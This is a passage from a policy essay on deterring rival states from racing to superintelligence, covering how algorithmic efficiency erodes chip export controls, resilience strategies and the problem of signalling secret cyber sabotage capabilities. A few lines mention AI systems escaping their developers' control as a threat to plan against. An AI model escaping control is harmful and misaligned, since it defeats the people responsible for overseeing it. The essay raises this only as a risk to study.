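
Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips becomes less restrictive over time. Roughly speaking, a model's capability depends on

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

where algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, efficiency has doubled, and every chip in the world is worth twice as much for training.

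Suppose a dash would need 100 units of compute with today's algorithms, and export controls hold a project to 1. If efficiency triples every year, that one unit does the work of 3 after a year, 9 after two years, 27 after three and 81 after four. It reaches 100 after about 4.2 years. In general,

years to catch up = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency)

Published estimates of the yearly growth range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

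| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until the project has all the compute it needs | Years until it has a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 16× | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The last column matters because deterrence can fail before the project has caught up. Assume, crudely, that the project's chance of success is proportional to its share of the necessary compute. If the chance is 50% with all of that compute, it is 0.5% with a hundredth of it, and the government gains nothing by trying. With a tenth, the chance is 5%, and trying starts to be worthwhile. A limit that would keep the project from succeeding for four years might therefore deter the government for only two.

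The project's physical compute may grow as well. If China's own factories doubled the project's supply of chips every year while efficiency tripled, effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and the gap would close in 2.6 years instead of 4.2. Restrictions on chipmaking machines are meant to prevent this growth in chip supply.

### How researchers estimate the growth of efficiency

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023, measuring how well the models predicted the text in two standard collections. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, a 2.8× reduction a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months. At those extremes, the hundredfold gap in the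 example would take 2.8 or 7.8 years to close. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains developers have since made in post-training.

The research institute Epoch AI thinks the true rate is higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, it says the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, a range that includes the table's 6×. It also warns that the evidence is weak and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Most of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms, which makes little difference to a project short of chips as long as it can get the data.

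The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it, to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling.

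The results varied widely. The requirement fell about 30,000× a year at a score of 45 but only 2× a year at a score of 50. The 2× estimate rests on two models released five weeks apart. The median was 16×, and an average weighted toward the scores the author trusted was 57×. The author forecast 20× for the next year, with an 80% chance that the true rate would be between 2× and 200×. In the example, a 20× rate closes the gap in a year and a half, but the interval runs from ten months to more than six years, which is too uncertain for a government to plan around.

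In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suspected that two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. The author removed both and found that the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and partly because newer models do more of their computing while answering questions, which an estimate of training compute leaves out.

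But Shah also thought 3× was too low. His forecast started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. He expected a model with a similar score to need about 3 × 10²³ a year later, roughly a thirteenfold fall. The author also thought this quite likely. So for developers reaching a level others have already reached, a rate above 10× a year seems more plausible than 3×.

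### Why a limit may last longer than the table suggests

The highest estimates, in the rows for 16× and 60×, measure how quickly followers can match a model that already exists, so they apply to a state that is content to follow. Followers can train their models on the leading model's output, they know that the result is possible, and they may learn how the leader achieved it. A state that dashes wants to be first and has nobody to copy, so the rows for 3× and 6× are probably the better guide to a dash.

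Better algorithms also help the leader. If the United States has 100 times China's compute and both have the same algorithms, its effective compute stays 100 times China's as the algorithms improve. China would reach today's frontier after 4.2 years, but the frontier would have advanced by then. A decisive advantage depends on the gap between the two, so the limit can keep denying a rival that advantage long after it stops denying the rival any particular ability. This does little to reassure a state that fears what the rival's model can do, such as design a dangerous virus, or fears that the rival might lose control of it. The limit would also stop denying a decisive advantage if the leader paused and the rival did not.

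New algorithms may be less useful to a project with little compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that in experiments on small models, using around 10¹⁵ calculations, all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of only about 8× over an older design called the LSTM. At 10¹⁶ the gain might be 20×. Gains measured at the scale of leading models are much larger, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, does best with a lot of compute. This limit probably matters less to a state under export controls, since DeepSeek's model used hundreds of millions of times more compute than these experiments.

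The same research found that progress was uneven. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. A limit on compute might therefore hold for years and then fail quickly after one discovery, leaving the state that relied on it little time to find an alternative.

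A project short of chips may not be able to make such a discovery itself. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones had needed a great deal of compute to develop and test, because researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* takes this as a reason to doubt that AI could improve very quickly through better software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that if AI systems could keep improving their own software without more hardware, limits on hardware would be irrelevant to how powerful AI became. The historical evidence supports the XLab team, but it comes from human researchers, and automated ones might learn more from small experiments. Even then, a state with limited compute would first need enough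 to develop those automated researchers.

A finished model also needs chips to run. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a country running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. With a hundredth of the chips, it could run only 100, unless it found a way to run each copy on fewer chips. Limiting compute would therefore reduce both the chance of success and its value, so it is partly denial of payoff.

Finally, the state imposing the limit could tighten it. To hold a rival's effective compute constant, the limit has to shrink as fast as efficiency grows. A limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,700 after three years if efficiency triples every year, or to 24, enough to fill three ordinary servers, if efficiency grows 16-fold a year. By then it would apply to universities and small businesses, and to chips the rival already owned. Persuading a government to give those up is compellence,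 which is harder than refusing to sell it more.

### China's short lag

China's lag of six and a half months is short for a country with roughly a sixteenth of America's AI computing power. Closing a sixteenfold gap in that time through efficiency alone would require efficiency to grow about 170-fold a year, nearly three times the highest estimate above.

That is hard to believe, and the short lag has other explanations. Several American companies share the American total and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, may have trained on banned ones, and have been able to learn from American models. The short lag is therefore weak evidence for very fast algorithmic progress, but it is good evidence that a sixteenfold advantage in compute does not produce a long lead over a rival that is allowed to follow closely.

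Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. A third country under a strict limit on compute could run such a model without training its own. Such a limit can therefore do little to deny a rival abilities that open models already have. It can still restrict how many copies the rival runs and how far it advances beyond the open models.

### Training across many sites

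A limit on the size of data centres gives developers a reason to spread training over several smaller ones, which is called distributed training. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. Connections between cities are much slower than those inside a building, so the sites have to exchange information less often, which can make training less efficient. However, no single site looks like a large AI project. In April 2026, MIRI published a post on catching covert distributed training during an international pause.

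The November rule is meant to deal with this by counting linked data centres together. According to Morrison Foerster, facilities count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That seems to cover a training run spread over several rented sites. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, so somebody still has to notice that the sites are working together.

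The threshold is also fairly generous. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations that went into DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This estimate leaves out the experiments before the final training, and a leading model in late 2026 needs far more calculations. But every gain in efficiency lets a company do more with 750 chips, so BIS would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep it equally strict.

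### Moving the red line to chips

The erosion of limits on compute matters for MIRI's proposal to draw red lines earlier, at chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres. A rival that crossed one of these lines would still be far from superintelligence, so the side making the threat would have more time to respond than if the line were at automated AI research.

However, the first condition on MIRI's checklist is that the target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line, and algorithmic progress makes this harder to satisfy every year. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a data centre limit set at a hundredth of the computing power a dash needs would stop satisfying the condition after 4.2 years, unless the states enforcing it lowered it. Stopping chip factories would have a similar problem, because better algorithms would make existing chips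 more useful. If the United States and China both stopped making advanced chips, three years of progress at the same rate would make their existing stock 27 times as useful for training, less whatever wore out.

States that comply would also give up more under the proposal, because MIRI aims to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of deterring dangerous steps within it. In the previous section's example, sabotage needed a 64% chance of working when the threat covered only a dash, but 93% when it covered a country's whole frontier AI industry. A red line at chips is close to the second case, though a chip factory may be easier to disable for a long time than an AI project.

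The state making the threat would also have to accept the limits if the arrangement were mutual. The American economy is now heavily invested in making more chips, and Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. MIRI asks why states have not yet gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Part of the reason may be that export controls put most of the cost on the rival, while a red line at chip production would put much of the cost on the state that drew it.

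## Making AI dominance pay less through resilience

A state that can't stop a rival's project with sabotage or chip controls can still deny the rival the payoff by making sure that success brings little power over other countries. In the earlier model, the dash stopped being worthwhile when V, the value of the prize, fell from 100 to 10.

Most proposals for reducing the gains from AI dominance rely on resilience, which RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. A resilient state doesn't have to draw a red line, because protections such as backup generators work however far a rival's AI research has advanced. It often doesn't need to know who caused the damage either, as Jackson (2026) points out in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*.

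Resilience also remains useful late in a race. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to study two states that would both prefer restraint but could secretly cheat. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish a cheater. Eventually, the only measures that may still deter cheating are those that affect what happens after AGI arrives, such as resilience, if states build it early enough.

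### What the winner could gain

The largest gain from AI dominance would be the ability to disarm a nuclear rival. Early superintelligence probably couldn't disarm a large and varied arsenal, and the defender can make this harder by adding submarines, mobile launchers and spare communication links. Small improvements can make a large difference. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers had a 37% chance of destroying them all. If better decoys cut the chance for each one to 95%, the chance of destroying them all falls to 0.6%. The defender could use the survivors to punish the attacker, but their survival alone would defeat an attacker who wanted to remove the danger of retaliation.

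The winner might also threaten to shut down other countries' electricity, banks or hospitals. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate in kind (The Washington Times, 2025). Better cybersecurity would make such attacks harder, and a country that could restore its electricity in two days instead of two months would have less reason to give in if one succeeded.

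Jackson recommends keeping ways to run infrastructure without AI, such as manual controls and alternative communications, even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He has accidents in mind, but the same fallbacks would help against an attack. In his example, a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers so badly that technicians had to repair them by hand, at an estimated cost of $13 billion worldwide. An attacker would cause such a failure deliberately and try to repeat it after the repairs.

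A country that dominated AI could gain economic leverage by threatening to cut off countries that depended on its AI. Those countries can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers, building their own data centres and using open-weight models, which keep working even if the supplier's government objects. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than 700 million times, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. But a country relying on downloaded models would still need chips, and it would fall behind if developers stopped releasing new models. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which advocates MAIM, calls American reliance on Taiwan for AI chips a glaring vulnerability and urges more production at home.

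Finally, the winner could use AI to manipulate foreign politics, for example by impersonating officials or spreading false stories. Jackson suggests teaching people to be sceptical of what AI tells them and to check important claims with people or institutions they trust. He thinks marking AI-generated images could help but may be fragile. Political manipulation is probably the hardest gain to reduce, because its defences are hard to test. A government can't easily find out whether its voters would resist persuasion that is far more effective than any they have met, whereas an electricity company can test its manual controls.

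Some invented numbers illustrate what resilience could achieve against all of this:

| What the winner gains | Value without resilience | Value with resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Disarming attack | 40 | 5 |
| Cyber coercion | 20 | 8 |
| Economic leverage | 15 | 8 |
| Political manipulation | 10 | 7 |
| Benefits at home, such as new medicines | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 43 |

With a prize of 43, the dash is still worth 16.5 to the government. Other countries' resilience doesn't reduce the benefits at home, which are worth 15, but the government might get most of these without dashing, by adopting AI a little later. If it could get 12 of the 15 that way, the prize from dashing would fall to 31 and the value of the dash to 10.5. Resilience alone would not deter this government, but sabotage would then need only a 68% chance of success to deter it, rather than 90%.

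### Staying close behind

The winner's gains over other countries all depend on the size of its lead, so a state can reduce them all by staying close behind. A leader whose rivals will match it within weeks has little time to turn its AI into weapons or leverage. The Cipher Brief estimates that China lags by only two to three months, less than half the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours estimated, and sees no threshold in AI that would give anyone a decisive advantage.

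A short lag is less reassuring if AI speeds up the leader's research. In that case, following closely denies the leader its advantage only if the follower can automate its research too, which takes a lot of compute. American chip controls make this harder for China. They lower the chance that a Chinese dash would succeed, but they also make an American dash more rewarding, because China would take longer to catch up.

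Jackson gives a different reason to doubt the value of being first. He borrows a comparison from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, likening the race to develop advanced AI to a sprint followed by a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of using it. He expects accidents to be a normal part of the marathon, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued they are in any complicated, tightly connected system. A country that handles accidents better could therefore overtake the one that won the sprint. It could also learn from the winner's mistakes, and might not have to pay the winner's development costs.

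Jackson describes four possible futures, in which the worldwide effect of AI ranges from a large net benefit to a large net cost. He graphs the middle two for a runner-up whose accidents cost 5% less than the winner's, and the runner-up comes out ahead in both. If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and accidents cost the winner 98 and the runner-up about 93, the winner gains 2 a year and the runner-up about 7. Even if the winner starts five years earlier, the runner-up's total gains overtake the winner's about two years after the runner-up starts.

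This result depends on the costs nearly cancelling the benefits. If accidents cost the winner only 20 a year, the runner-up saves just 1 a year and needs 400 years to make up the same head start. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when AI brings a large net benefit, but thinks it is worth having because nobody knows whether AI will do so.

He presents resilience as a source of competitive advantage and doesn't claim that it would deter anyone. He also leaves out futures in which the winner gets an overwhelming and lasting lead, and mentions only in a note that rivals might try to deny the winner the benefits of winning. His argument might still discourage a government that wants to dash for economic reasons, since it gives that government reason to expect less from winning. But a government that expects to disarm its rivals would have little reason to care about a 5% difference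 in accident costs.

### Resilience while the race is still on

Jackson describes his approach as a companion to the AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026. Under Rideout, the United States would try to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, rather than concentrate on winning the race or try to slow it down. To do this, it would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI produced.

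*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, lists hardened infrastructure, spare capacity, dispersal and protection for key personnel among the resilience measures. It also describes two proposed agencies, a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous applications.

According to the same review, Frelinger and Mueller think that a sprint to AGI depends on too many assumptions: that the United States would get there first, that the advantages would come quickly, that rivals would not attack beforehand, that the lead would last, and that American society would cope with the disruption. Even if each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. Their RAND colleague Matt Chessen similarly argues in *Maintaining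 Freedom of Action* (2026) that seven other strategies, including deterrence, a moratorium and acceleration, each depend on unresolved assumptions.

Rideout depends on fewer assumptions, partly because it doesn't require an exact definition of AGI. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that most of the argument would apply to any AI with similar abilities.

Mazarr calls his own proposal Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

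1. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries did not expect it to subjugate them.
2. The United States would learn as much as possible about AI development in China and elsewhere, and improve its ability to trace attacks.
3. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
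4. It would make its AI infrastructure and its whole society more resilient.

He considers resilience the most important part. It would include hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating data centres. For society, it would include much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, public training and plans for running essential services when systems are damaged.

Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, and he thinks leaders on both sides will see this and stay calm. Most reports of Chinese official thinking support him so far, describing experts who expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if a single, obvious threshold appeared.

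Rideout is supposed to deter war and aggression during the transition. Mazarr wants to remove the fears that could lead to a preventive war and to preserve guaranteed retaliation, which is a threat of punishment. He also expects many future dangers to come from terrorists, criminals and AI systems that escape control, which a smaller geopolitical prize would not deter. Neither strategy is mainly meant to stop a rival from starting a dash, but both could discourage one indirectly, because a government that no longer expects the winner to dominate has less reason to hurry.

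### Whether defence can keep pace

The anonymous reviewer's main objection is that an AI able to improve itself could get ahead faster than anyone could adapt, so riding out the transition might only postpone defeat. This is most worrying for cybersecurity. Suppose a rival's AI finds 10 serious weaknesses a month in a country's power grid, and engineers take three months to fix each one, so about 30 are open at any time. If a better model finds 40 a month, 120 are open, and engineers would have to fix each one in about three weeks to get back to 30. Defenders could use AI to find weaknesses first, but fixing them may mean shutting down a power station.

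Simple defences are less exposed to this problem. Nobody can hack a valve that a worker turns by hand. Spare transformers remain useful after the attacker's next upgrade, at least until the attacker can destroy them. Resilience that depends on recovery should therefore last longer than resilience that depends on spotting every intrusion. It would do less against an entirely new weapon, which is why Frelinger and Mueller also want countermeasures.

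The reviewer doubts that new agencies would produce countermeasures quickly, since new defence bureaucracies have often slowed decisions down. The reviewer also finds a contradiction in Rideout, which doubts that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI but expects an intelligence centre to notice dangerous uses of AI in time. These tasks are somewhat different, since a fleet of satellites for finding submarines would be easier to see than progress in a laboratory, but a new cyberweapon might stay hidden until someone used it.

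Private companies own much of what needs protecting, and they may not spend enough on protecting it. A company gains less from protecting itself if failures can still reach it through its suppliers, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Jackson suggests that companies work together on this, or that governments take the lead. Duplicating data centres would also take engineers away from building better models, so the reviewer questions the claim that Rideout is relatively cheap.

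### Whether resilience feeds the race

A country can install manual controls, stockpile spare parts and build quieter submarines without having the best AI. Finding weaknesses before a rival's AI does, or designing defences against weapons that the AI invented, probably requires AI nearly as good as the rival's. A country could buy access to such AI from the leader, but the leader could cut it off in a crisis.

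For this reason, resilience could lead both countries to race even if each only wanted to be safe. Mazarr asks the United States to stay level with its rivals in AI, and China could reasonably adopt the same policy. If each overestimated the other's progress, both would speed up. This race would be milder than one for dominance, since a country that wants to stay level can slow down when its rival does. But it would have to know that its rival had slowed down, and concealing data centres, as Mazarr also recommends, would make that harder. Mitre similarly warned in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AGI might spur China to race.

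Resilience at home also makes a state's own dash more attractive. In the earlier example of a 20% risk of losing control, better preparation that cut the loss from 400 to 200 would raise the value of the dash from −5 to 15. Jackson presents a version of this as an advantage, saying that resilience supports racing toward more advanced AI because it hedges against the risks. But a state that prepared in order to discourage its rivals from dashing might become more willing to dash itself.

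### Showing resilience to a rival

Resilience deters a rival only if the rival knows about it. Some kinds are easy to show. A navy can let everyone count its submarines without revealing where they are, and a city can announce an exercise in which its water company works for a week without computers. Recovery is generally easier to demonstrate than secure software, because a government can publish how quickly power returned after an outage without publishing a map of its network. But an exercise that goes badly would reveal weaknesses, and a government that holds only exercises it expects to pass will persuade few people.

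A government planning a dash might also expect superintelligence to overcome other countries' current defences. Suppose those countries' resilience would reduce the prize from 100 to 10 if it held, but the government thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence would defeat it and win the full 100. The expected prize is then 64 and the dash is worth 27. So resilience, like a threat of punishment, has the least effect on governments that expect the most from superintelligence.

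Resilience might even alarm a rival. The anonymous reviewer warns that Beijing could see American hardening as preparation for a breakout, even if Washington meant it to reassure. Protecting hospitals, water supplies and nuclear communications looks less suspicious than protecting data centres, since any country has reasons to do it. But a country that expects to suffer less from retaliation might also be more willing to provoke it.

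Leaving the largest training sites exposed would cause less alarm and suit MAIM, but it would not satisfy Mazarr, who wants to make a pre-emptive strike on American AI impossible. The United States could try to make hardened sites less alarming by letting foreign inspectors see what they were used for, but the inspectors would also learn where the sites were and how to attack them.

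## Deterring with sabotage capabilities that must stay secret

A government can count its rival's submarines, but it can't easily tell whether the rival's hackers are already inside its AI laboratories. Evidence of that access would make the government believe the rival's threat of covert sabotage, but would also help it find the way in and close it.

Suppose a state has hidden access that gives it a 90% chance of stopping a dash, which was enough to deter in the earlier example. If the rival thinks the chance is only 20%, it values the dash at 35 and goes ahead, although it will probably fail. If the state proves that it has the access, the rival closes it, and the true chance might also fall to 20%, in which case the proof doesn't deter the rival either.

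### Why missiles are easier to show

During the Cold War, Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let satellites photograph their bases. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) points out that the Soviets lost little by this, because an enemy who knew all about the missiles still could not stop every one. A cyberattack, by contrast, works only if the defender has overlooked something. The Stuxnet worm took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its targets could patch their systems within weeks of its discovery. A zero-day, a software flaw that nobody else knows about, can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public.

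Gartzke and Lindsay describe a cyber commitment problem, in which a state can't show a rival its access to the rival's systems because it can't trust the rival not to act on what it learns. They compare this to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States of its ability to attack, because Washington could not credibly promise to leave its fleet where it was. They conclude that cyber operations are much better for winning a conflict than for deterring one.

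A state may also not know which sabotage capabilities it will have later. Borghard and Lonergan observe that a government that wants to retaliate in cyberspace may lack the right capability at the time, and that the effects of using one are uncertain. An AI project can change its software or move to new data centres between the threat and the dash, so a state might be unable to carry out even a threat it made honestly.

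### Secret access to a rival's nuclear command

Gartzke and Lindsay are mainly concerned with secret cyber operations against the systems that control nuclear weapons. They imagine a crisis in which each side raises the risk of war to make the other back down. The outcome depends on whether one side has compromised the other's command system, whether the victim detects an intrusion, and whether it can remove it:

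| | No real compromise | Real compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Victim detects nothing | Stable deterrence | War becomes more likely |
| Victim detects an intrusion but can't remove it | Attacker can bluff | Attacker can coerce |
| Victim detects an intrusion and removes it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Alarms are sometimes false, so the victim may detect an intrusion that never happened. The most dangerous case is a real intrusion that the victim has not noticed. The attacker knows it need not back down, while the victim stands firm because it thinks its missiles still work. Gartzke and Lindsay think this could happen between the United States and North Korea. When the victim knows about an intrusion but can't remove it, it may accept a compromise, or it may fire its weapons before it loses them.

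The argument is theoretical, and its proponents acknowledge that secrecy prevents anyone from checking it against actual arsenals. CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet military communications with electronic warfare, is a partial precedent. Washington could not use it to deter Moscow without revealing it, but the Soviets learned of it anyway through a spy in NATO, according to Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove*.

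The same mismatch could undermine threats against an AI project. A government that did not know a rival had access to its laboratories would start a dash it would otherwise have avoided. Secret access could also weaken threats of punishment. If the dashing state had secretly disabled its rival's nuclear command, the rival would keep threatening retaliation it could not carry out, and the dashing state would ignore the threats.

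The mismatch may lead to war in a nuclear crisis, but in an AI dash the side making the threat may still get what it wants by sabotaging the project. Keeping its access secret is therefore less of a disadvantage if it only wants the project to fail.

### When revealing pays

States do sometimes reveal secret capabilities. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) suggests that a government should ask whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. CANOPY WING was hard to replace and apparently easy to counter, so the United States hid it. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, which let it show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were too bureaucratic to change their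 procedures quickly.

In their later *International Security* article, *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long argue more broadly against the view that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Much of the earlier work considered crises, when fighting may be near and secrecy is most valuable. During a long peacetime competition, a state has more time to benefit from looking strong and to replace what it gives away. Green and Long tested their two conditions on American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War and found that the case fit. This is only one case, but it resembles the AI competition reasonably well, since that may also last for years.

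For an AI project, these conditions favour keeping secret a flaw in one laboratory's software, because the engineers could probably fix it within days of learning about it and the attacker might not find another. They favour revealing threats that exploit things a project can't change quickly, such as its need for enormous data centres. But those threats often involve missiles, which a government is less likely to use than covert sabotage, so the capabilities that are easiest to reveal are often the ones a rival least expects anyone to use.

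Secrecy also creates problems for the state that holds the capability. Green and Long report that officials in classified war games sometimes learn only that a secret capability exists and will work; one participant called this "magic pixie dust". Leaders who know so little about a capability can hardly decide when to threaten to use it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon too secret to practise with may fail when used.

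### How long a revealed capability lasts

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, thinks academics exaggerate how quickly a flaw becomes useless to attackers once it is revealed. Defenders still have to understand the flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere. Healey (2023), in *The Lingering Power of Cyber Brandishing*, gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Developers took two weeks to produce fixes, and nearly a year later about a quarter of downloads still contained the flaw. He also cites a RAND analysis of 5.2 million attempted attacks, in which 66% used flaws at least five years old.

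These figures cover all victims, including organisations with hardly any security staff. A government preparing a dash would presumably protect its project better. Healey accepts that a capability loses its value fastest when it threatens a single well-defended target, but he notes that even the US State Department needed days or weeks to expel Russian hackers in 2014. The average organisation takes 75 days to contain an intrusion after detecting it.

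In a military crisis, 75 days of access could be enough. But an AI project's dash might take a year, and 75 days would cover only about a fifth of that. The threatener would also have to use its access early, when the project had the least to lose. To deter the rival throughout the dash, the threatener would have to find new ways in, and the rival would have to expect this.

### Ways to threaten without giving the secret away

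A limited demonstration is the most direct option. Healey suggests that hackers could make a power grid's lights flicker at a chosen time, or leave a calling card in a sensitive system. According to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, using up a valuable security flaw can show resolve because it is a sacrifice, and the choice of flaw can show how much the attacker cares. But a demonstration gives away information about the capability, and it can look like the start of a real attack.

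A demonstration works better for a state that has several ways into a rival's systems. Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that the state threatening it has one way in or many. If a state with many would always demonstrate one, but a state with only one would do so 10% of the time, a demonstration should raise the rival's estimate that there are many from 50% to 91%. This assumes that a state with only one way in is reluctant to waste it. If the rival responds by searching all its systems, it may also find the ways in that were not demonstrated.

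A state can also rely on a general reputation. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained one from the discovery of Stuxnet and from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about American surveillance. But Washington wanted neither disclosure, and the leaks ruined methods that its spies had taken years to develop. A rival also can't tell from a reputation whether the state can reach a particular project, and may think its own security is better than that of earlier victims.

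Vague threats don't reveal secret capabilities, but they are easy to fake. President Biden once told Vladimir Putin that the United States had significant cyber capability without saying what it was. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a target can't distinguish such a warning from a bluff. A weak state can gain more from sounding strong this way than a strong state can.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity by noting that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly what would count, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. Rivals may have other reasons for leaving the grid alone. The example also involves an unclear red line backed by weapons that everyone knows about, whereas a threat of covert sabotage would be ambiguous about the weapon too. The example therefore supports ambiguity about sabotage much less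 than it first appears to.

Governments can make a vague threat harder to abandon by publicising it. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American officials telling reporters about plans to target Russian leaders and elites if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. Failing to act after such interference would have damaged the administration's credibility. Such publicity can show that a government is willing to act, but not that it has the capability to do so.

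A state could also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe an apparent success from the 1980s, when the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft existed but fed it false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes similarly recommends revealing the ability and concealing the technical data. This is harder when a capability depends on access to a network, because its effect shows the victim where to start looking. Partial disclosure might still lead a rival to spend money on the wrong defences, a benefit that Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* considers in military competition generally.

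Finally, a state can cause failures without explaining them, so that its rival comes to expect trouble. This protects the method as long as the rival blames its own engineers. The United States allegedly tried something similar against North Korean missiles. The Cato Institute notes that after its predecessor had used cyber operations, the Trump administration still had to decide in the summer of 2017 how to make North Korea give up its missile tests and nuclear programme. The operations may have caused damage, but they had not persuaded North Korea to stop.

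### Volt Typhoon as a signal

China's intrusions into American infrastructure are an example of a secret capability that became a signal once it was discovered. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that researchers link to the Chinese state, has for years broken into networks at ports, water utilities and airports. *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025) reports that at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese foreign ministry official Wang Lei indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan. His remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*.

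China probably did not plan the intrusions as a message, because the hackers hid their tracks and sometimes deleted logs. By the time Wang spoke, the FBI had already dismantled KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers that the group had used. Hinting at responsibility therefore gave away little, since the Americans already knew about the campaign and suspected China.

But exposure did not end the threat. In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, revealed that Volt Typhoon had begun building a second network before the FBI's operation. The network, which the researchers named Silent Train, was made of chains of hacked devices that the group used briefly and then abandoned, as Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) explains. The lead researcher said that the group could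 build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims.

This supports Healey's view that exposure need not make a cyber capability useless, but for a slightly different reason. The Americans broke up one network and the group used another. A rival that sees this may reasonably expect the group to find a way in again, even if the rival can't predict where, and that expectation is a better basis for a threat than any single flaw.

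It is much less clear whether the signal deterred anyone. Accounts of the Geneva meeting say that American officials were startled, but not that they reconsidered their support for Taiwan. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi think that China's hacking gives it leverage in peacetime, but they want the United States to respond by improving its defences and imposing costs on China. A Chinese hint about access to American AI laboratories would probably prompt a similar response, starting with the laboratories' owners searching their networks.

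### Sabotage that nobody claims

Hendrycks and Khoja claim that sabotage can deter even when the target does not know who is responsible. This holds in the earlier model because the formula has no term for the saboteur's identity.

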